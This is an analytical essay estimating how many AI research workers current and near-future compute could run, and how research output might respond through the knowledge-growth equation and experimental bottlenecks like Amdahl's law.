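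Epoch AI also used a measure based on completed work. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has a set of mostly software-related tasks and knows how long skilled people take to do them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of work would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. At $10 per million tokens, an hour-long task cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 in that hour.

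Combining the two measures gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the median would have reached nearly 30 million by October 2026 if GPT-5 had remained the model in use.

The task-based measure is the better of the two because research consists of getting things done, not producing words. But it is still biased, because the tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the calculation leaves out the work of checking the results. A model that succeeds on half its attempts needs about twice as many tokens per success as one that always succeeds, and someone still has to identify which attempts succeeded.

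Token counts have also become harder to interpret since that estimate, because agents reread so much. An agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and at each step it rereads the record of everything so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. By August 2026, agents on OpenRouter were using 7.3 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion for people, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens were earlier material that the system had stored. A consultancy found that 96% of its own coding agents' input was old conversation. Rereading is closer to remembering than to new thinking, so a workforce estimate based on such totals should exclude it, which here would cut the estimate to about a seventh.

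Human thinking speed is also a useful check on how fast the copies work. Amodei based his estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed partly on models writing a page in about 20 seconds. If a page has 500 words, that is 1,500 words a minute, which is far faster than anyone writes but only four times the speed of human thought. The models' advantage was greater in reading, which took them a couple of seconds a page.

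### Why brain division gives fewer workers

Epoch AI compared its estimate of 7 million workers with the result of dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the brain's compute. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is enough for about 100,000 workers at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Epoch AI mistakenly described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, when it is only about 70 times smaller.

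Part of the 70-fold gap comes from a difference in working hours. Brain division counts brains that run day and night, while the token method counts people who work eight hours a day. A brain running for 24 hours supplies three working days, so brain division gives the equivalent of about 350,000 people, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

The table applies each method to the same 10^25 FLOP a day and expresses all the results in eight-hour working days.

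| What counts as one worker | FLOP/s while working | Working days supplied per day |
|---|---|---|
| A brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^17 | 3,500 |
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^15 | 350,000 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | about 5 × 10^13 | 7 million |
| GPT-5 at the tokens it uses on METR's tasks | 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.5 × 10^14 | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^13 | 35 million |
| Davidson's copy of GPT-4 | 10^13 | 35 million |
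| GPT-5 at human thinking speed | about 4 × 10^12 | 80 million |

The rest of the gap exists because a language model needs little computation to produce words as fast as a person thinks them. Human thought at 380 words a minute is about 8.4 tokens a second. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, a model keeping that pace uses roughly 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,000 times less than 10^15 FLOP/s. However, Epoch AI's median implies that GPT-5 needs about 2.7 million tokens per working day on real tasks, 11 times the human figure. This raises the computing power per worker to about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

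So existing AI workers use less computing power than Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, 10^15, but fall within his range of 10^13 to 10^17. This gives some support to premise 4, which requires AI researchers to run on about as much computing power as a brain or less. It doesn't show that 10^15 is too high for a brain, because Carlsmith estimated what would be enough to do everything a brain does, including seeing, moving and learning from experience, and GPT-5 does only some of that. A model that could do all of a researcher's work might have to be larger, think for longer over each step, or keep learning while it runs, all of which take more computation.

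The figure of 100,000 is also far below the 2.2 million brains that OpenAI's chips could run by the calculation in the previous section. That calculation counted all of the company's chips at the end of 2025 and assumed they ran at 65% of peak speed. Epoch AI counted only the chips that were running models a few months earlier, and its 10^25 FLOP a day is about 12% of those chips' peak on 8-bit numbers. A program that used the chips as efficiently as large blocks of arithmetic do could run about five times as many brains, so the number of AI workers depends partly on how quickly chips can move data.

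### Agents on the chips made through 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents the hardware built from 2025 through 2027 could run. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. They calculated how many chips like Nvidia's GB300 those shipments would be enough for, then multiplied that by the number of agents one such chip can run at once.

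They found that the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. If the agents never stopped, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. An agent working all 168 hours of the week matches about 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, so these figures imply roughly 33 to 170 million agents.

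With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which together would work as many hours as 8 billion people. In the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound.

The cheaper model's figure comes from a test on real hardware. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the test, which replays recordings of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at once. According to NVIDIA, the system must start each reply and write its tokens fast enough to meet set targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 served 57.5 agents and the older H200 only 1.4. If Li and Bye used the 57.5 figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. The same chips would each run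 only one to five agents on the best models. The choice of model therefore changes the size of the workforce by a factor of 11 to 57, far more than the uncertainty about how many chips there will be.

Memory matters so much because a language model stores intermediate results for every token an agent has read or written. An agent that has worked for hours has a long history, and the stored results for all of it take up fast memory while the agent is active. Li (2026) therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. This index is the measure used for the 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity. The index assumes each request adds only about 1,000 new tokens to the 262,000 already in memory. On that workload, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic.

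The 4.6-fold figure has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, and the growth will probably slow. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than the 4.6-fold growth in the total. Nvidia's next generation should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip over the GB300, compared with the GB300's gain of 8 times over the H200.

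Such ratios are still rough. In the coding test, the GB300's result was 41 times the H200's, five times the index's ratio for the same two chips. The test used one model and required minimum speeds, and an older chip may serve very few agents at those speeds even if it could serve many at lower speeds.

More efficient models could increase the AI workforce faster than new chips do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, found a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of answering one question from a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, using a model that gets at least 81.25% of the questions right. These falls don't translate directly into more workers per chip,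 because competition and cheaper hardware also lower prices, but a large part must come from models that need less computation for the same result. The first AI able to do a researcher's whole job will probably be among the most expensive models to run. The initial workforce would therefore be near the low end of the workforce estimates, but it could then grow several-fold a year on the same chips.

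These agents may not all be used. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But if AI developers' revenue continued to grow fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. So either prices will fall, demand will grow even faster, or many of the chips will be used for something else. However, Epoch AI had found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was apparently growing much faster than supply.

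### From agents to researchers

Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, so the number of agents measures computer use rather than work done. To convert agents to working hours, they count an hour of running as an hour of work. This may be about right for the tasks that models can do. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second continuously would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. Judging by GPT-5's record on METR's tasks, that is enough for between half a day and five days of human work, and Li and Bye's method counts a day of running as three working days. Waiting for programs to finish reduces the work an agent does in a day, while newer models may need fewer tokens, which increases it.

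A researcher-equivalent is a much more demanding unit, because research includes tasks that the agents can't do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's research tasks rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight. The rate also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

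More computing power can make up for some of these failures. If an agent succeeds on 35% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. This takes three times the computing power, and someone or something has to recognize the successful one. But copies of the same model often fail for the same reason. If a task is beyond the model, running more copies won't help, and a human researcher will still have to do it even if all their other tasks are automated.

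OpenAI's spending shows that token counts can be a poor measure of how much research gets done. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. At the $10 per million tokens that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5, $2,400 buys 240 million tokens. That is a thousand times as many as a person thinks in a working day, or enough for 30 to 300 days of work on METR's tasks. The token count is approximate because OpenAI's current models may cost more per token, while tokens that a model rereads cost less.

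Yet the researchers value their agents at far less than a staff of 30, let alone a thousand. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, 60% of the team with agents would be worth as much as the whole team without them, so the agents working for each remaining person would do the work of about two-thirds of a colleague. The survey question was hypothetical, and researchers probably use agents for many tasks that are barely worth doing because they don't pay for them. Even if the two-thirds estimate is several times too low, it implies that counting tokens overstates today's AI research workforce by a factor of ten or more.

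The conversion would change if AI could do the whole job, as premise 4 supposes. Suppose it could by the time the chips made through 2027 were running, and a tenth of their capacity went to research. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, Li and Bye's estimate for the best models would give 14 to 70 million researcher-equivalents, compared with about nine million human researchers. If it took ten agents to do one researcher's work, there would be 1.4 to 7 million, which would increase the world's research workforce by 16% to 78%. If it took a hundred, there would be 140,000 to 700,000. Research output might not grow in proportion to the number of copies. But the leading AI companies employ only about 10,000 people in total, so even 140,000 researcher-equivalents would be an enormous addition to AI research.

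## How research output responds to more researchers

Doubling the number of researchers would probably not double the number of discoveries. Some newcomers would repeat work others were already doing, and once researchers had solved the easier problems, only harder ones would remain. Economists describe both effects with a single equation for the growth of knowledge. They can use it to estimate how much research output would rise if AI multiplied research effort, and to identify which assumptions the estimate depends on.

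### The knowledge-growth equation

Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually infer them from total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces with a given amount of labor and capital. The equation is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, and its yearly growth rate represents research output.
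- S is research effort.
- α is a constant that adjusts for the units.
- λ is the exponent for duplicated effort. At 1, twice the effort yields twice the output. A lower λ means that researchers working in parallel duplicate more of one another's work.
- β is the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. At 0, a given amount of effort always yields the same growth. The higher β is, the faster that growth shrinks as technology advances.

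If research effort rose tenfold overnight, technology would not yet have advanced, so research output would rise by a factor of 10^λ. Output would be 10 times as high at λ = 1, 5.6 times at λ = 0.75 and 3.2 times at λ = 0.5.

The gain then fades. Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 2.4, and effort grows by 4% a year both before and after the tenfold increase. Before the increase, technology improves by 1.25% a year. The extra researchers raise that to 7%, but the rate halves after about eight years because they have already found the easier ideas. The first decade brings some 36 years' worth of progress at the original rate. In the long run, the rate returns to 1.25%, which is λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. A larger workforce therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, unless effort also keeps growing at a higher rate than before.

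Economists don't agree on λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) use 1 as their baseline and 0.75 as an alternative. They note that one economist has considered values above 1, since researchers can also help one another. They expect more duplication when research expands quickly than when it grows over decades. An AI workforce that arrived within a year or two would be an extreme case, so a value of λ that fits the past might be too high for it.

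### Falling research productivity

If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by dividing growth by research effort, a ratio they call research productivity. They measured effort as the number of highly educated workers that spending on research and development (R&D) could have hired.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth of 35% a year, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how much of each company's research one counts as chip research.

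For the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so the country has had to double its effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant. Research productivity has also fallen in most of the other cases. However, it rose by one measure of cotton research, and the years of life saved per clinical trial on cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling steeply. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern outside the United States.

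A rapid fall in research productivity doesn't always mean a high β, because productivity also falls quickly when research effort grows quickly. In chips, productivity fell by 7% a year while technology grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues get 3.4. At that value, a given amount of effort yields half as much growth once technology has improved by 23%, compared with 32-fold at a β of 0.2. A large AI workforce would therefore stay productive for much longer in a field like chip design than in the average field.

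In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had increased. Firms' patenting was about as closely linked to their productivity growth as before, but the part of growth that patents don't explain had declined.

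Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article on an earlier version of the study, reports that firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as they did in 1977. A breakthrough patent here is one whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. But the stock market values the average patent less than it used to. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms with a larger share of sales. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers another explanation. The returns to R&D in US manufacturing have risen sharply since 1976, but new technology also seems to make rivals' technology obsolete sooner, so the gains don't last.

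Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms also file them for legal and strategic reasons. But if Fort and colleagues are right, researchers run out of ideas much more slowly than a β of 3.4 implies, and AI could increase the flow of new technology more than the equation predicts. The effect on the economy would be smaller, because inventing more things doesn't remove the obstacles to using them.

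### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) forecasts a century's progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the paper estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. AI effort hardly affects the total while it is small compared with human effort. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate.

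They estimate the effect on technology using the equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. They define a century of progress as 100 years of growth at 1.25%, which raises A about 3.5-fold. Fitting this into a decade means technology must advance ten times as fast, which takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the research effort. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must also grow ten times as fast as before, at 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort grows smoothly instead of starting with a jump, it must roughly double every year, for a total increase of about 1,000-fold.

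In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold every year after parity, or ten-millionfold in a decade. Under the equation, that growth yields more than 300 years' worth of progress.

### Whether AI effort would grow that fast

The 25-fold figure is the product of two annual changes: the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. The first estimate has held up so far, since the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Research effort grows 25-fold a year only if research keeps its share of the available computing power.

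The tenfold figure is less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge, which fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in under three years. They also argue from trends in training. Each year, developers train with 4.5 times as much computing power and use it about three times as efficiently, so effective computing power grows more than tenfold. They assume that each doubling of effective computing power halves the cost of running a model of a given ability, so that cost would also fall more than tenfold a year.

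But one of their footnotes supports a slower rate. If developers divide extra training computation evenly between larger models and more data, getting the same ability from a model half the size takes four times the training computation. A tenfold improvement in training would then cut the computation needed to run a model by only a factor of 3.2, and AI effort would grow eightfold a year. The yearly price falls of 5-fold to 13-fold mentioned earlier fit the higher rate better, though more efficient models account for only part of them. Yearly growth of anywhere from 8-fold to 25-fold seems defensible for recent years.

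Whether such growth would continue after parity depends partly on when parity comes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply, probably within a decade. If AI reaches parity only after that, much of the fastest growth will already be over. The current web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that larger training runs may bring smaller improvements than before, and that high scores on science questions don't mean a model can replace a researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think parity is likely within two decades.

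Their conservative scenario allows for this by assuming that training runs have stopped growing. It still has efficiency improving 2.5-fold and computing power for running AI doubling every year for a decade. The assumption about computing power is not very conservative. Chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, or about 20 times as much after ten years. Ten years of doubling is a thousandfold increase, so the world would also have to spend 50 times as much. Spending on AI data centers and chips is already close to 1% of world output, so this would take about half of today's output. The share would be smaller if AI made the economy much larger or chips much cheaper.

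However, the conclusion doesn't require spending to grow. With constant spending, efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year and cheaper chips would together raise AI effort about 3.4-fold a year, more than the doubling needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. The forecast fails if spending stays flat and efficiency gains slow to less than about 1.5-fold a year. After parity, the forecast therefore depends mainly on whether developers keep finding ways to run equally capable models with less computation.

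AI research effort grows about 82 times as fast as human effort when counted in doublings, which is the measure that matters for exponential growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse overstate the margin by dividing annual growth rates, 2,400% by 4%, to get 600. They argue that AI progress could slow by a factor of 100 and total effort would still grow much faster than before. But if doublings came 100 times less often, AI effort would grow by 3.3% a year, more slowly than human effort does now. A century of progress in a decade requires about one doubling a year, compared with 2.3 in the conservative scenario and 4.6 at the 25-fold rate.

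### From effort to output

The same equation can be applied to a jump, which would take much less time than a century of progress compressed into a decade. The table starts at parity, holds human effort constant, and gives research output as a multiple of its earlier trend. It allows for ideas getting harder to find, with β set so that the earlier trend is 1.25% a year.

| Yearly growth in AI effort | After 1 year, λ = 0.75 | After 2 years, λ = 0.75 | After 1 year, λ = 0.5 | After 2 years, λ = 0.5 |
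|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | 3.6 | 9 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 25-fold | 10 | 49 | 4.8 | 19 |

If research consisted only of thinking, and AI effort grew fivefold a year, research output would jump within two years even with heavy duplication of work. With AI effort only doubling each year, output would accelerate greatly, but this would hardly be a jump.

The larger multiples come from applying the equation far outside the range of experience. US research effort rose 23-fold in about 80 years, while the conservative scenario raises effort ten-millionfold in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative in which output rises with the logarithm of effort, because each additional researcher finds less useful work to do in parallel. In that version, ten million times the effort makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, even before ideas get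 harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade would then no longer be clear.

The case for a jump is weakened less. Two years of fivefold growth would bring total effort to 26 times the human level, which is close to the increase the United States has already experienced. The logarithmic version then gives 3.4 times the earlier output, much less than the 9 times in the table but still several times the trend.

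Another objection is that formal research explains only part of productivity growth. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, private and public R&D together have accounted for about 0.4 percentage points a year of US total factor productivity growth since 1988, or half the total. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest. If AI sped up only research, research's contribution would have to grow 19-fold for productivity as a whole to grow ten times as fast. At λ = 0.75, this takes about 51 times the research effort instead of 21.5 times. If effort grows 25-fold a year, the extra effort adds a few months. But the objection still means that even a large jump in research output would raise economic growth less than the equation suggests.

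Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied AI research, where the numbers of papers and patents have doubled about every ten years while computing power has doubled about every two. They explain the difference by giving computing power an exponent of 0.2 and researchers 0.8, based on payroll's share of research organizations' output. Ten times the computing power then yields 1.6 times the output, while ten times the researchers yields 6.3 times. Computing power has contributed little per doubling because people used it as a tool. With an AI that could do a researcher's job, the same chips would count as researchers, the input with the larger exponent. But scores on AI tests have improved much faster than the number of papers, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years on an index that combines thousands of tests, so the size of the exponents depends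 on what one counts as output.

AI researchers are divided on the overall argument. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)* asked whether AI that did nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41% to 60% chance of being broadly right, as in earlier surveys going back to 2016. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within 30 years.

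### Faster thinking and greater numbers

The equation counts effort the same way whether it comes from more researchers or faster ones. But a researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work, and can build each step on the one before. At λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers produce about 32 times the output. Ten times as many researchers, each thinking ten times as fast, would produce about 56 times the output (10 × 5.6). The same number of researchers thinking a hundred times as fast would produce a hundred times the output, if everything else in research sped up equally.

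So far AI has had little advantage in speed. At 50 tokens a second, an agent takes about 15 hours to write the 2.7 million tokens that GPT-5 needed to do a day of human work. By working through nights and weekends, it would get about twice as much done in a week as a person. Most of the growth in AI effort would therefore come from running more agents, where duplicated work reduces the gain, unless developers use more of their progress to make each model faster or able to do the same work with fewer tokens.

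Thinking for longer is a different advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI that concentrates on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes. This could matter most in mathematics and other fields where a long argument has to be worked out in order and dividing the problem among a thousand people helps little.

### Shared learning and shared mistakes

Learning a field takes people longer as knowledge accumulates, which is one reason ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones showing that the age at which inventors first patent has risen and that research teams have grown. Copies of an AI system start out fully trained, and a later improvement can reach all of them at once. To the extent that β reflects the time people spend learning, it should be lower for AI.

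By a similar argument, λ might be closer to 1 for AI systems than for human researchers. When a country hires more researchers, it may have to hire less able ones, because the most able have usually chosen research already. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication effect to this decline in average ability. Copies of an AI system are all equally able, so adding more of them would not cause this decline.

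But identical copies tend to fail for the same reasons, which changes λ in the opposite direction. Human researchers differ in their training, tastes and hunches. Some of the resulting disagreement is useful, because someone usually pursues an idea that most of the field has dismissed, while a million copies of one model might all dismiss it.

Developers could reduce this problem by giving copies different instructions, training them on different material or mixing several models. A single company could also assign each copy a different question, whereas rival human laboratories rarely coordinate this way. We can't determine how these effects balance from estimates of λ based on human history. If copies were very alike, the table's λ = 0.5 columns could be too optimistic.

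### What better researchers are worth

Developers can also use their progress to make AI researchers better instead of more numerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could be worth far more than the 25-fold growth in numbers. In some fields, the best human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, measured mainly by citations. They also cite Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong players.

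In the earlier example, where a tenth of researchers produced half of the important results, each of them produced five times as many as the average researcher. Raising every AI researcher from the average to that level would increase output fivefold without adding any copies. If the better researchers also hindered one another as much as a workforce five times as large would, output would rise 3.3-fold at λ = 0.75.

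Citations probably exaggerate differences in ability. Well-known researchers attract more money and better students, and they get more attention for the same work. Several people are often close to the same discovery, so the one who makes it first may have brought it forward by only a year or two. If every researcher were as good as today's best, many of them would compete for the same few great discoveries.

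Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how hard it is to express better methods as a number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 300 billion hours to determine the protein structures AlphaFold predicted in a year. The world's nine million full-time researchers work about 16 billion hours a year, so by this count AlphaFold did about 18 years of the world's research. But science did not advance by 18 years, because most of those structures were not worth the hours it would have taken to determine them by experiment.

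## Experiments, computing time and other limits on research

Drug researchers can now look up the likely shape of almost any protein, yet developing a drug still takes about a decade because the other steps are no faster. The knowledge-growth equation leaves those steps out, since it counts only research effort. If AI multiplied the thinking in research while laboratories, computers for experiments and patients for trials stayed as scarce, output would rise by less than the equation predicts.

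### One slow step

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and 20 on waiting for a laboratory. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes 20 days, so output rises fivefold at most. If thinking took only half the time, output can at most double. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (slow share + fast share ÷ speed-up of the fast part)

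Most of the gain comes from the first improvements. In the 80-day example, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project 3.6 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it only 4.8 times as fast. Beyond that, a far more intelligent AI would make the project almost no faster.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to biomedicine. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing both a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The 5% is illustrative and leaves out data analysis and writing, which AI can also speed up. But faster thinking alone could make a project several times as fast only if thinking took up most of the project's time.

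Amdahl's law assumes that each discovery needs as much slow work as before, but with more thinking available, researchers can sometimes plan their experiments better and so need fewer of them. A laboratory that saves on salaries can also buy more equipment. How much slow work limits research depends on how easily researchers can replace it or get more of it done.

### The elasticity of substitution

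Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages and companies then use 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, the ratio doesn't change and the elasticity is zero.

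The standard formula assumes that the elasticity, σ, is the same at every scale:

output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here L is thinking work, K is the other input, such as experiments, and a is the weight on that other input. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term with L shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes abundant. Output then approaches a ceiling that only more K can raise. If σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but each doubling of thinking raises output by the same percentage, always less than 100%. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can fully replace the other input.

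The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level when K stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

The ceilings come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which puts economists' estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. Those values correspond to elasticities of substitution of about 0.45 to 0.87 and ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. A widely cited estimate of the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7.

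A small change in the elasticity (σ) moves the ceiling on output greatly but has much less effect on the output gained from the first hundredfold increase in thinking. Raising σ from 0.83 to 1 removes a ceiling of 32 times starting output, but with 100 times the thinking, it raises output from 6 times the starting level to 10 times. For a jump within a year or two, whether the elasticity is nearer 0.5 or 1 matters more than whether it is 0.83 or 1.

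### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them, while machines, which include microscopes, particle accelerators and ordinary computers as well as AI, can do only some. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. The result depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a bottleneck parameter θ, which works like ρ in the formula above.

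Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which means an elasticity of 0.5. The limit on progress is then simple:

largest speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of present spending on tasks that stay slow)²

About a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to things other than labor. If all the machines bought with that money became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, with the other two-thirds still slow. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.5 times because it doesn't count the money saved on machines, which would let the laboratory hire 50% more people and multiply progress by another 1.5.

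| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Spending on tasks that stay slow | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| Those and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
| All human tasks, with other machines unchanged | 1/3 | 9 |

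Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks to make progress ten times as fast, however intelligent it is. If it took over 60%, it would have to make machines about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at 80% about 10 times would be enough. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human researchers' work required a physical presence.

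The last row of the table applies Jones's formula to a case close to premise 4, in which AI does everything researchers do but the instruments don't improve. The ninefold speed-up depends on using the money saved on salaries to buy three times as much equipment. Until that equipment is in place, the limit is threefold. Laboratories and telescopes take years to build, so threefold is the better estimate for the first year or two. Even that may be too high, because salaries also pay for manual work.

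These limits are very sensitive to θ. At θ = −0.5, they would be ninefold with today's equipment and 27-fold with three times as much. The best evidence for −1 is a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But the study measured how the abilities of team members combine, and the same value doesn't necessarily apply to how thinking and equipment combine.

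Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that a huge improvement at one task does little by itself, but weaker evidence about an AI that could do most tasks, which is the case where Jones's own model allows a large speed-up.

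The model's predictions also vary by field. Very intelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but it might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly. Bottlenecks again limit the gains when research results reach the economy, because sectors that improve slowly hold back total output. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that automating all cognitive labor, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50% even if the AI were infinitely productive.

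### Experiments in AI research

Research on AI needs no animals or patients, and its experiments run on the same chips as the AI systems doing the research. This removes many physical delays, but it also means a company has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments are already the scarcer input. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the program perhaps five times as fast. The article very roughly guesses that AI companies use 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. It concludes that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of a company's existing researchers, the company should run no copies of it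 and save the chips for experiments.

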